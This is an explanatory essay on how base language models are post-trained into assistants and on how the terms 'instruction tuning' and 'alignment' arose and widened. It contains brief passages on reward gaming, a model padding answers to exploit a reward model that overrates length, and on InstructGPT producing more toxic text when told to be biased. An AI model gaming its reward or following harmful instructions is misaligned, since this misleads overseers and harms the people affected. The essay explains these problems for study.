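# "Alignment" and "instruction tuning" as names for the post-training of language models

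## How a base model becomes an assistant

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Developers build it by pretraining a neural network on trillions of tokens from web pages, books and code. The result is a base model, which continues text. ChatGPT and similar assistants are base models that their developers trained further to answer questions, carry out some requests and decline others. Post-training is the neutral name for all training after pretraining. Authors also call all or part of it "instruction tuning" or "alignment", but they disagree about which parts each term covers.

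That disagreement is hard to follow without knowing the steps that turn a base model into an assistant, and one request can illustrate most of them: explain the moon landing to a six year old in a few sentences. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a widely used textbook, prints the response from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model: "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." Though useless as an answer, this is quite a reasonable continuation, since a line like the request may well appear on a web page in a list of similar lines. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model continues the prompt as if it were "text on a random webpage".

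### Supervised fine-tuning

The simplest remedy is to train the model on good answers. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a model based on GPT-3, and many later developers copied InstructGPT's training method. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors wrote prompts and example answers. Together with prompts from OpenAI's customers, these gave a training set of about 13,000 prompts. Further training on prompts paired with the desired responses is called supervised fine-tuning, or SFT.

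Suppose a contractor's answer to the moon prompt begins "People went to the Moon". Call the prompt x and the tokens of the answer y₁, y₂ and so on up to yₙ. The loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

where p is the probability the model gives to each token after everything before it. If the base model gives "People" a probability of 0.01 as the first word after the prompt, that token adds 4.6 to the loss (with natural logarithms). Once training has raised the probability to 0.5, it adds only 0.7. The same happens at every later token, and over thousands of examples the model shifts from continuing requests to answering them.

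Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss as pretraining, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, but on different data. Training code also usually masks the prompt: its tokens still serve as context but don't count towards the loss, so the model learns to produce answers rather than users' questions. The masked share can be large. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a post-training recipe from Amazon, reports that 27.0 billion of its 44.5 billion SFT tokens, or 60.8%, count towards the loss. The rest are system messages, user turns and tool output.

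SFT also teaches a format. Developers wrap each turn of a conversation in special markers that show who is speaking and where the turn ends, and the model learns to stop at the end of its own turn. *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of an online book on RLHF, includes a small exercise in which a one-billion-parameter base model at first rambles, repeats the prompt and garbles the markers, but after a few hundred training steps gives short answers and stops. When the training examples are tasks phrased as instructions, SFT is usually called instruction tuning, which dates from projects such as FLAN that rewrote existing language-processing datasets as instructions.

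A model that learns to copy demonstrations has no way to learn to do better than the people who wrote them, a limit that Park (2026) calls a ceiling in *Post-Training of Large Language Models*, a lecture at Georgia Tech. Yet someone who could not write a good explanation for a six-year-old may still recognize one.

### Preference training

Preference training trains a model on judgements of which response is better. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, gives two answers to a prompt asking for an explanation of the moon landing for a six year old. Answer A says the Apollo program culminated in a successful lunar landing in 1969, with a spacecraft descending to collect samples. In answer B, people build a special rocket, two astronauts walk around on the moon, and they come home safely to tell everyone what they saw. Both answer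 the request accurately, but a labeller who considers the child's age will probably pick B.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model turns such choices into scores. This reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, r. Ouyang and colleagues made theirs from a model that had already been through SFT, removing the final layer, which produces token probabilities, and training it to output a score instead. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

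P(B preferred to A) = σ(r(B) − r(A)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If B scores 2 and A scores 1, the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that a labeller prefers B. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same probability, because only the gap matters. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. OpenAI's labellers ranked four to nine responses at a time, so each ranking supplied 6 to 36 pairs. The training labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the reward model summarises somewhat noisy opinions, and those opinions come from a particular group of people.

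The language model then goes through reinforcement learning. It generates responses to new prompts (OpenAI used about 31,000, with no human answers attached), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called PPO changes the language model so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The objective has two terms:

maximise: average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained model has moved from the SFT model it started as. It is the average, over responses from the trained model, of the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the trained model gives a response and the probability the SFT model gives it. Training penalizes this divergence because the reward model only approximates human judgement. Park gives the example of a reward model that slightly overrates long answers. Without the penalty, the model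 would learn to pad its answers.

A larger β makes the penalty stronger. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from a known result about the model that does best on this objective. That model gives each response its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose answers A and B, which have rewards 1 and 2, were equally likely under the starting model. With β at 1, the best model is 2.7 times as likely to give B as A. With β at 0.1, it is about 22,000 times as likely.

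Direct preference optimization (DPO) rearranges this result to express the reward of a response as β times the logarithm of the factor by which its probability has risen, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when two responses are compared. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that developers can apply directly to the language model. Training on this loss raises the probability of the preferred response in each pair relative to the rejected one. It requires no separate reward model, and the language model does not have to generate new responses during training.

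When OpenAI tested InstructGPT, labellers liked plain GPT-3's outputs least, followed by those of GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt containing worked examples, then those of the SFT model, and they liked those of the model after reinforcement learning best. The largest InstructGPT beat GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons. Its answer to the moon question, as Axios reported it, begins "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw". OpenAI said the whole procedure took less than 2% of the compute and data used for pretraining. In its announcement of the model, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), it described the procedure as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had.

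### Safety training and verifiable rewards

Safety training is any training meant to make a model refuse or avoid harmful outputs, for example by refusing a request for ways to embezzle money. When training InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had labellers prioritise helpfulness even when a user asked for something potentially harmful, and left the harder design decisions to later work. OpenAI described reliable refusal as an open problem in its announcement.

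Later developers have used both kinds of training described so far. Jurafsky and Martin describe an experiment by Bianchi and colleagues that needed only SFT. The experimenters took harmful questions from existing datasets, had a language model paraphrase them and write safe replies, checked the replies by hand, and mixed the resulting examples into an ordinary instruction-tuning set. Five hundred such examples were enough to reduce harmful outputs substantially. Park describes the two phases of Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic. In the SFT phase, a model criticises and revises its own responses against a written list of principles, then trains on the revisions. In the reinforcement learning phase, an AI system, rather than people, provides the preference labels.

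Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) bases the reward on whether a response passes an automatic check, rather than on preferences. Developers choose tasks that a program can mark, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a coding task with tests. Lambert credits the name to Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, and its popularity to DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025. The moon prompt is a poor fit for RLVR because such a program could check that the answer is no more than a few sentences long, but could not check whether a six-year-old would understand it.

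### How recent pipelines order the steps

After the InstructGPT sequence of SFT, reward model training and reinforcement learning, developers can collect new comparisons on the improved model and repeat the process. Pipelines from 2025 and 2026 are longer and differ more from one another.

Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because its developers released every intermediate stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, trained a reasoning model, Think, by SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. Their Instruct model, which answers without writing out a chain of reasoning, goes through the same three steps but starts from Think's SFT checkpoint instead of the base model, so it receives SFT twice. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), the developers chose this starting point because it improved mathematics and code without making answers longer. A third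 variant, RL-Zero, goes straight from the base model to RLVR. The term "base model" is also imprecise here, because the developers deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces in the last part of pretraining. For the 32-billion-parameter Think model, post-training took about 9 of the 56 days from the start of training to final evaluation.

Amazon's Rufus-Air is trained in eight stages, starting with SFT, followed by reinforcement learning for reasoning, for coding and for instruction following, then three stages of practice with tools, and finally RLHF. Chang and colleagues put RLHF last because a judge's opinion of an open-ended answer is the easiest reward to game, and a late stage leaves the model less training in which to game it. RLHF still raised the model's win rate on a creative-writing benchmark from 38.6% to 53.0%.

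Other developers skip preference training. According to *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), Mellum 2 went through only SFT and RLVR, because a program could check the answer to every prompt in the reinforcement learning data and a learned reward model would have added noise. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, reports that developers often skip preference training entirely for reasoning and agent work. A model can therefore go through extensive post-training without any preference training, the step some people call "alignment".

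### Methods, goals, processes and properties

SFT, RLHF, DPO and RLVR are training methods. Following instructions, being helpful and refusing harmful requests are goals that developers train for. Park's lecture rightly lists methods and goals separately, because they don't correspond one to one. Bianchi and colleagues used SFT to make a model safer. Chang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to follow instructions, and that stage alone raised its score on IFBench, a test of exact compliance with instructions, from 63.8 to 77.8. The everyday names blur this distinction. "Instruction tuning" and "safety training" are both named after goals, but "instruction tuning" usually means one method, SFT, while "safety training" doesn't specify a method.

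"Alignment" can also refer to either a process or a property. Ouyang and colleagues mean something developers do to a model when they write of "our alignment procedure". But their paper also has a section on measuring how "aligned" the models are, meaning the degree to which a system's behaviour or aims match some stated standard, in this case the user's intentions. A model can go through the whole process and still be only partly aligned. OpenAI concedes in its announcement, whose title begins with "Aligning", that the resulting models are "far from fully aligned or fully safe". The training made the models more truthful and somewhat less toxic, but did not significantly reduce bias on the two benchmarks the researchers used.

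Prompting alone can also make a base model follow instructions to some extent. Adding a few worked examples to the start of the prompt made GPT-3 noticeably better at doing what users asked, according to labellers' ratings, without changing its parameters.

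## Where the term "instruction tuning" came from

The term "instruction tuning" came from research on getting language models to perform new tasks, not from an attempt to build an assistant. In early 2021, work in natural language processing (NLP) relied on hundreds of separate datasets, each for one task, such as translating sentences or judging whether a film review was favourable. A model trained on one dataset was usually poor at the others. GPT-3 could only sometimes perform a task zero-shot, meaning from a description with no worked examples. Several groups therefore trained models on many described tasks at once, hoping the models would get better at tasks they had not been trained on. The groups published within about six months of one another and gave the method four different names.

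### Four names for a similar method

*Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions* (Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) introduced Natural Instructions, a collection of 61 tasks and 193,000 examples built from guidelines that researchers had written for crowdworkers, the people paid online to produce datasets. Such guidelines define the task, warn against mistakes and often give good and bad examples. Mishra and colleagues trained BART, a small language model, on some of the tasks and tested it on others. It did 19% better on the unseen tasks when given the instructions. It also improved as the number of training tasks grew, but only with instructions. The paper uses the phrase "learning from instructions" and calls its goal "cross-task generalization".

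Zhong, Lee and colleagues published *Adapting Language Models for Zero-shot Learning by Meta-tuning* in the same month, April 2021. They turned 43 classification datasets into yes/no questions such as "Does the tweet contain irony?" and called training on this meta-dataset, or dataset of datasets, "meta-tuning". A network given the same training without pretraining did no better than guessing, so they concluded that meta-tuning teaches a model to use what it learned in pretraining. They also described next-word prediction as "misaligned" with the objective of answering prompts, meaning only that the two training objectives differ, without reference to values or safety.

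The name that lasted, "instruction tuning", came from a Google paper, *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021). The paper italicizes the term, defines it as fine-tuning on "a collection of datasets described via instructions", and cites nobody for it. The preprint dates from September 2021, but the current text is its fifth version and cites work from 2022. The only change of terminology in its change log concerns the words for datasets and task clusters, so the method's name probably goes back to the first version. Someone else may have used the phrase earlier.

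The T0 model followed a month later. For *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) invited the research community to write prompts for existing datasets, and 36 people from 24 institutions contributed. They called the method "multitask prompted training" and used that name for Google's work too, which they said "shares largely the same method". They were also more cautious about why it worked, taking no position on the leading hypothesis that models learn to understand prompts as instructions. They claimed only that prompts are a natural format for training on many tasks. The name "instruction tuning" goes further, because it suggests that the instructions themselves matter, an idea Wei and colleagues went on to test.

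### How FLAN worked

Wei and colleagues called their model FLAN, for Finetuned Language Net. They took 62 datasets and sorted them into 12 clusters by type of task, such as translation, summarization and sentiment analysis. For each dataset they wrote ten templates that described the task in ordinary language. Up to three of these reversed the task, for instance by asking for a film review instead of asking whether a review was positive.

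In natural language inference, for example, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The CommitmentBank dataset pairs "At my age you will probably have learnt one lesson" with "It's not certain how many lessons you'll learn by your thirties". For T5, an earlier model, the prompt was the dataset's initials, "cb", followed by the two sentences with labels. GPT-3's prompt resembled a quiz on a web page and ended "true, false, or neither? answer:". FLAN's template labels the sentences as premise and hypothesis and ends with the question "Does the premise entail the hypothesis?" Classification templates also list the permitted answers, which for this dataset are yes, no and "It's impossible to say". The dataset's label is the response the model should produce.

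Wei and colleagues then applied SFT to LaMDA-PT, a base model with 137 billion parameters, on a mixture of these examples, with at most 30,000 from each dataset and a random template for each example. Training took about 60 hours. The untuned model handled such instructions badly. When asked to translate "The dog runs" into French, it continued with "The dog runs after the cat", much as GPT-3 had continued the moon prompt with another prompt.

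To test whether FLAN could do unfamiliar tasks, the researchers removed whole clusters from training. The model they tested on translation, for example, was trained without any translation datasets. When two clusters were very similar, such as inference and paraphrase detection, they removed both. The FLAN results therefore come from several models.

FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, on 20 of 25 datasets. For each dataset, that count uses the template that scored best on a small labelled development set. Sanh and colleagues avoided this kind of selection because it leaks information about a task that is supposed to be new to the model, and they reported the median over all prompts instead. Wei and colleagues also report averages over templates, which are mostly somewhat lower. FLAN gained little on tasks that already looked like ordinary text to be continued, and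 it beat its base model on only three of seven commonsense and coreference tasks.

### Model size and the role of the instructions

Wei and colleagues repeated the training on models of five sizes. It clearly improved performance on held-out tasks for the models with 68 and 137 billion parameters, but worsened it for those with 8 billion or fewer. They suggested that learning the roughly 40 training tasks might use up a small model's whole capacity, leaving none for new tasks.

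T0 is evidence against a general size limit. Sanh and colleagues saw gains in a model of only 3 billion parameters and offered two possible reasons for the difference. Their base model, a version of T5, had first learned to fill in missing words and only later to continue text, and their prompts were more varied. One prompt had the user pose as a Quora administrator deciding whether to merge two posts. Neither group tested these explanations directly, so the result at 8 billion parameters may be specific to Google's models and data.

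A second experiment removed the instructions from training. If training on many tasks were enough by itself, this should have made little difference. Each score below is an average over four held-out task clusters: inference, reading comprehension, question answering and translation.

| What the model received in training | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction | Please translate this sentence to French: "The dog runs." | 55.2 |
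| The task and dataset name | Translation: WMT'14 to French. The dog runs. | 47.0 |
| The input alone | The dog runs. | 37.3 |

The lowest score exaggerates the effect. A model trained on bare inputs has to guess which task it faces, and at test time it meets instructions for the first time. Dataset names make a fairer comparison, because they do identify the task. (The 47.0 comes from using the names at test time as well. With instructions at test time the score was 46.6.)

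The table leaves out the untuned model, LaMDA-PT, but its zero-shot scores elsewhere in the paper average about 38.5 on the same datasets. Those scores used prompts written for GPT-3, so the comparison is rough. It suggests that training on named tasks produced about half of FLAN's gain, and phrasing the tasks as instructions produced the rest. Using ten instruction templates per dataset instead of one made almost no difference to FLAN, while adding datasets and clusters helped. Sanh and colleagues, however, found that extra prompts helped T0, and thought the greater variety of their prompts might be the reason.

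### What the FLAN paper was for

Wei and colleagues asked whether fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions improves performance on unseen tasks. They also hoped that a model responding to ordinary requests would be easier for non-technical people to use.

The word "align" does not appear in the paper or its appendices. "Safety" occurs only in a test item about a climber who clips in his rope "for support and safety". "Harm" occurs only in the ethics statement, which refers readers to other work on the risks of language models. The statement also warns of two possible side effects of instruction tuning. Biases in the labelled datasets could carry over to new uses of the model, and a model that needs less expertise to operate could increase the associated risks as well as the benefits. The paper mentions training to reduce a model's bias and improve its fairness only as future work.

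"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" does not describe FLAN as aligned with its users' requests, although the model could be described that way in hindsight because it does more of what they ask. The paper measures success by the answers already in the datasets, and people were not asked whether FLAN's responses were helpful or acceptable.

### How the term widened

Instruction tuning in FLAN's narrow sense is SFT on existing NLP datasets rewritten as instructions. The term's wider sense covers SFT on any requests paired with suitable responses, whether people or models wrote them.

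The narrow sense first spread to neighbouring projects. In *Super-NaturalInstructions*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) expanded the 61 tasks of Natural Instructions to 1,616, with the help of 88 contributors, and called their training "meta-training". According to *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue of models, Google's Flan-T5 appeared in November 2022 and was trained on 1,836 tasks, some of which came from the T0 and Natural Instructions collections. *The Flan Collection* (2023) describes the resulting dataset as an "instruction tuning collection" that unifies the most popular earlier ones, so Google's term now covered data that other groups had collected under other names.

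Wang, Mishra and colleagues also applied the term to InstructGPT. They list it with T0 under the heading "Instruction-tuned models", even though they note that OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train it. Their heading covers models trained to follow instructions, whatever the training method. The revised FLAN paper discusses InstructGPT as related work and describes its training more carefully, as both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

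The data changed more with *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022), in which a language model writes its own training examples. The researchers started with a pool of 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written without consulting existing datasets. They repeatedly showed GPT-3 eight instructions from the pool and had it write new ones, then inputs and answers to go with them. For classification tasks, GPT-3 had to choose the answer first, because otherwise it tended to write inputs that fitted only one label, such as correct sentences for a task about detecting grammatical errors. After removing near-duplicates and malformed examples, the researchers had about 52,000 instructions with 82,000 examples.

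Many of the examples had wrong answers. In a sample of 200, one of the researchers judged 92% of the instructions to describe a valid task but only 58% of the answers to be correct. SFT on these examples still raised GPT-3's score on unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, measured by overlap with reference answers, compared with 40.8 for an early InstructGPT model. Before this training, GPT-3 usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop at the right point. Examples with wrong answers can still teach a model basic skills such as responding to the request and then stopping.

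Some of the new tasks had no correct answer. In one generated example, a pet writes to its owner to complain of neglect. FLAN's correct responses came from datasets, but whoever supplies the pet's letter has to decide its length and tone, and what counts as a good one. OpenAI's contractors had made the same kinds of decisions when they wrote example answers for InstructGPT. With assistant-style data, instruction tuning therefore began to teach judgements about quality as well as the ability to do a described task.

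Instruction tuning could also pass on judgements from another model. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) describes how Stanford University's Alpaca used Self-Instruct to generate requests but took the answers from text-davinci-003, a later InstructGPT model. Wang, Kordi and colleagues point out that OpenAI's later models used additional data or RLHF algorithms such as PPO. A developer who uses only SFT can therefore copy some of the results of another developer's preference training. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment* also extends Self-Instruct to produce adversarial requests, the kind people use to provoke bad behaviour, which gave instruction data a purpose it did not have in FLAN.

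| Project | Name for the training | Source of the instructions | Source of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Instructions, April 2021 | Learning from instructions | Guidelines for crowdworkers | Existing datasets |
| Meta-tuning, April 2021 | Meta-tuning | The researchers | Existing datasets |
| FLAN, September 2021 | Instruction tuning | The researchers | Existing datasets |
| T0, October 2021 | Multitask prompted training | 36 contributors | Existing datasets |
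| Super-NaturalInstructions, April 2022 | Meta-training | 88 contributors | Mostly existing datasets |
| Self-Instruct, December 2022 | Instruction tuning | GPT-3, from 175 human-written tasks | GPT-3 |

These papers date the wide sense only roughly, because their authors revised them after the dates in the table. The heading that covers InstructGPT, for example, may be later than April 2022. The title of the Self-Instruct paper is firmer evidence for the term "alignment". A reference list in *SELF* (2023) gives the December 2022 preprint's title, which already began "Aligning language model". In the current text, Wang, Kordi and colleagues describe doing instruction tuning "to align the LM to follow instructions better". Here instruction tuning is the training, and alignment is its intended result, meaning only that the model follows instructions better.

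By August 2023 another group had called a form of instruction tuning "self-alignment". In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) had a model write instructions that existing web pages could answer, pick the best pairs, and train on them. They presented this as a way to build a model that follows instructions.

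## How "alignment" became the name of a training step

Researchers in language technology used the word "alignment" long before there were chatbots. In machine translation, it means matching the words of a sentence with the words of its translation. An alignment between "The dog runs" and "Le chien court" links "dog" to "chien" and "runs" to "court". Statistical translation systems estimated such links from large collections of translated text, and the word is still used this way. An unrelated sense, about whose wishes a system serves, came mainly from people thinking about machines far more capable than any translation program. It took about eight years for the word in that sense to become a name for fine-tuning.

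### Values and interests

One early use of "alignment" concerned ordinary software. Shapiro and Schachter (2002), in *User-agent value alignment*, started from the principal-agent problem, in which someone has to delegate a job to an agent with different values, without a guarantee of being able to trust it. Here the principal is a user and the agent is a piece of technology that can perceive and do only a few things. They gave a constructive proof that one can always create the conditions for trust between the two. The paper drew little attention, and a contributor to *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, a LessWrong forum discussion, counted 18 citations of it.

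The phrase became known through Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook. *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014), a comment published on the website Edge on 14 November, is about machines that are very good at making decisions. Such a machine chooses whatever scores highest on a utility function, a numerical measure of outcomes written by its designer. FHI, a research institute in Oxford, quoted Russell as writing that this function "may not be perfectly aligned with the values of the human race".

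Russell explained in a set of slides that if the designer leaves out something people care about, the best policy by the machine's measure will often push that thing to an extreme, so a small mismatch can do a lot of damage. A system told only to make paper clips, for example, has no reason to leave metal for anything else. Russell wanted AI researchers to aim for intelligence "provably aligned with human values" instead of intelligence alone. In a piece for Edge, he imagined machines that would hold a long conversation with people, and study their literature and history, before doing anything serious. He also expected the problem to arise for relatively unintelligent systems that work among people.

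The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had until then called its subject "Friendly AI", adopted the word within weeks. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview*, dated 23 December 2014, applies "aligned with human interests", or simply "aligned", to a smarter-than-human system that "reliably pursues beneficial goals". MIRI's researchers wanted a theoretical understanding of why anyone should be confident in such a system, and did not think it enough that the system seemed to work in practice. Their supporting papers dealt with subjects such as decision theory and reasoning under logical uncertainty, not with training the models of the day.

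Accounts of who chose the word conflict. In *When was the term AI alignment coined*, another forum discussion, a contributor who worked on MIRI's list of papers recalls that Russell suggested it to MIRI in 2014. Another contributor asked Russell at an event and reports that he denied coining it. Both could be right, since Russell might have passed on a word he had met elsewhere. The drafts are better evidence for the date. MIRI's researchers were still writing "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 and had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November, and Russell's comment appeared between the two. Even before the switch, they had written "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers". They left out "value" so that readers would not mistake one part of the problem, getting a machine to learn what people value, for the whole.

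The word had reached a wider public by April 2015, when Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* introduced Russell as someone who wants intelligent machines to "remain aligned with human values". In all these uses, alignment is either a property that a system might have or the problem of giving it that property. The problem was unsolved, so there was no procedure for the word to name.

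### From values to intentions

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI until 2021, defined the word more narrowly. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, he used "intent alignment" to mean "the property that your AI is trying to do what you want it to ...". He had used much the same definition since 2018, when he gave the example of an assistant that buys apples because it thinks its operator likes them. If the operator prefers oranges, the assistant has made a mistake but is still aligned, because it was trying to do what the operator wanted, and knowing more would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned.

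The contributor who counted citations of the 2002 paper traced the spread of "AI alignment". Christiano, who had earlier called his subject "AI control", renamed his blog "AI Alignment" sometime between 2016 and 2018. A newsletter took the name in April 2018, and the Alignment Forum, a website for research discussion, opened that July. Russell came to prefer "provably beneficial AI" and "the problem of control" to "alignment". The contributor therefore thought that nearly everyone who says "AI alignment", including the teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, got the term at least partly from MIRI.

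In November 2018, Leike, Krueger and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, published *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They defined the "agent alignment problem" as how to build agents that act as their users intend, a definition OpenAI later applied to language models. They traced the problem back through philosophers and computer scientists to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics.

Leike and colleagues use a formal setting based on reinforcement learning, but without a reward function. An agent takes actions in an environment and receives observations. Its policy gives a probability for each possible next action, based on everything that has happened so far. Normally a reward function also scores what happens, as the points do in an Atari game, but a task such as answering someone's email does not come with one. The best policy therefore depends on what the user wants, which the user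 has to communicate in some way. A solution is any policy whose behaviour accords with the user's intentions.

They proposed to learn the missing reward function from the user's feedback, which is the core of RLHF. The plan depends on two assumptions: that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging a result is easier than producing it. They insisted that success was not guaranteed.

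Christiano defined alignment by what a system is trying to do, while Leike and colleagues defined it by behaviour, which is much easier to measure than motives. An agent that brings apples to someone who wanted oranges fails their definition because it has not done what the user intended, whatever it was trying to do.

They also set aside the questions of whose preferences the agent should follow and how to combine those of different people, and considered only one agent with one user. They left human values, Russell's main concern, out of their problem statement. They also applied the term to existing tools, writing that BLEU, a standard automatic score for translations, is not aligned with its users' intentions because a system trained directly to raise it produces degenerate translations. For new systems, they thought it would be enough to be confident that these were "more aligned than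 the current systems", which makes alignment a matter of degree and something researchers could improve straight away.

### The assistant as a test case

Leike and colleagues wrote about agents in general. In December 2021, Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, a company founded that year, turned to language models in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They argued that alignment researchers had previously had an excuse for working on toy problems or pure theory, since no general-purpose, highly capable AI was available to study, but that large language models had removed this excuse. People can ask a text assistant for almost anything, so it can fail in many ways, and researchers can compare methods on the same system. To colleagues who expected very capable AI to pose different problems, they replied that an aligned system at the current level would be the best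 place from which to study the harder cases. They added that repeated failure would also be informative, as a reason for more caution about building and releasing larger models.

"A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" defined an AI as aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless". Being helpful includes asking for missing details and steering people away from ill-informed requests. An honest assistant gives accurate information and does not claim abilities it lacks. A harmless one politely refuses dangerous requests, such as a request for help building a bomb. The researchers chose the three words because they are easy to remember and seem to cover most of what people want from an aligned AI. They acknowledged that the criteria are partly subjective and sometimes conflict, and said that whoever deploys an AI must take responsibility for how they define alignment.

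The three criteria were a practical stand-in for a more abstract definition in the paper's appendix, which defines alignment as the degree to which two agents rank outcomes in the same order. If A wants only for B's desires to be satisfied, A is maximally aligned with B, even if A fails through ignorance. Christiano's apple buyer would also qualify. An assistant that will always try to serve a group's interests, inform its members accurately and avoid harming them is therefore likely to be highly aligned with that group. The argument depends on "always" and "try", and neither is easy to check by reading a sample of a model's answers.

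In the appendix, the authors also explain why nobody can be aligned with everyone. If one person asks for help with a bomb to use on others, the assistant has to be unhelpful to that person or harmful to the rest. The authors considered a fourth H, "handleable", for a system that accepts feedback and carries out instructions as people intended. They thought honesty could also be reduced to the other two criteria, but kept it because they felt it deserved particular attention.

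For Askell and colleagues, alignment did not have to involve training. They first tested a prompt of 14 invented conversations with a well-behaved assistant, about 4,600 words in all, placed before the user's question. They asked whether this was "a workable baseline for alignment" and found that larger models did better with it on their tests of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They could then train a model to behave as though the prompt were always there, a method they called context distillation. The paper treats prompting, distillation and preference training as possible ways to align a model, so "alignment" there does not mean preference training alone.

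### Where the two traditions met

InstructGPT came out of the alignment tradition. According to a note on the first page of Ouyang and colleagues' paper, it was a joint project of the OpenAI Alignment team, led by Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike, who had moved from DeepMind. Christiano and Amanda Askell are also listed as authors, for work they did before leaving OpenAI. Leike, Christiano and Askell had each already published a definition of alignment.

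The InstructGPT paper's title, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, could belong to the instruction-tuning literature. Its review of earlier work puts alignment research under one heading and FLAN, T0 and similar projects under another. The paper describes InstructGPT as a direct application of RLHF to aligning language models, and as "also related" to the work on instructions. OpenAI combined the two in the title of its announcement, "Aligning language models to follow instructions."

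On the first two pages of their paper, Ouyang and colleagues argue for calling the training "alignment". A base model is trained to predict the next token on a web page, but users want it to follow their instructions helpfully and safely. Because these objectives differ, Ouyang and colleagues "say that the language modeling objective is *misaligned*". The researchers who introduced meta-tuning had used the word only for the difference in objectives. Ouyang and colleagues used it more broadly, citing invented facts and toxic text as results of the mismatch.

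If the fault is in the training objective, the natural remedy is more training with a better objective, which makes fine-tuning look like the obvious way to align a model. Christiano's definition supports that conclusion less directly. He had cautioned in 2018 against equating a machine-learning system's motives with the objective that developers optimised it for. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive success, but most human aims are about other things. Similarly, a new objective might change what a model does without making it try to do what its users want.

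### How OpenAI defined and measured alignment

Ouyang and colleagues had to define alignment before they could measure it in their models. They wrote that its definition had historically been "a vague and confusing topic", with several competing proposals. Following Leike and colleagues, they aimed for a model that acts in accordance with the user's intentions. In practice, they used the three criteria from Askell and colleagues and replaced each with something they could count.

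| Criterion | What an aligned assistant does, in Askell and colleagues' account | What Ouyang and colleagues measured |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Always tries to act in people's best interests | Labellers' preference ratings |
| Honest | Always tries to inform people accurately and never to deceive them | Made-up facts in tasks such as summarising, and truthfulness on a set of test questions |
| Harmless | Always tries to avoid harming people | Labels for content such as sexual material, violence or denigration of a protected group, and tests of toxicity and bias |

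The authors acknowledged what each substitution lost. The labellers had not written most of the prompts, so they had to guess what the customer wanted and could guess wrong. Judging honesty requires comparing a model's output with its beliefs, but nobody could determine the beliefs of "a big black box", so the authors measured truthfulness instead. For harmlessness, they first asked labellers whether an output was potentially harmful, but stopped because this required too much speculation about how someone would use the text. For example, a toxic paragraph might be harmful in a chatbot but useful as training data for a toxicity detector.

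The two definitions can also conflict. Ouyang and colleagues tried to combine them by counting truthfulness and harmlessness among the user's implicit intentions. That works for a user who wants a summary without invented facts, but not for one who wants abuse. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did, and Ouyang and colleagues called this readiness to follow harmful instructions perhaps the greatest limitation of their models. This behavior was aligned by Leike and colleagues' definition but misaligned by Askell and colleagues'.

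OpenAI's labellers put helpfulness to the user first during training, but in the final evaluations the researchers asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". So the procedure that Ouyang and colleagues called alignment trained the model towards a slightly different standard from the one they used to judge its alignment.

### Whose preferences

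Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligns GPT-3 with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and themselves, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'". A section of the paper describes who that group was.

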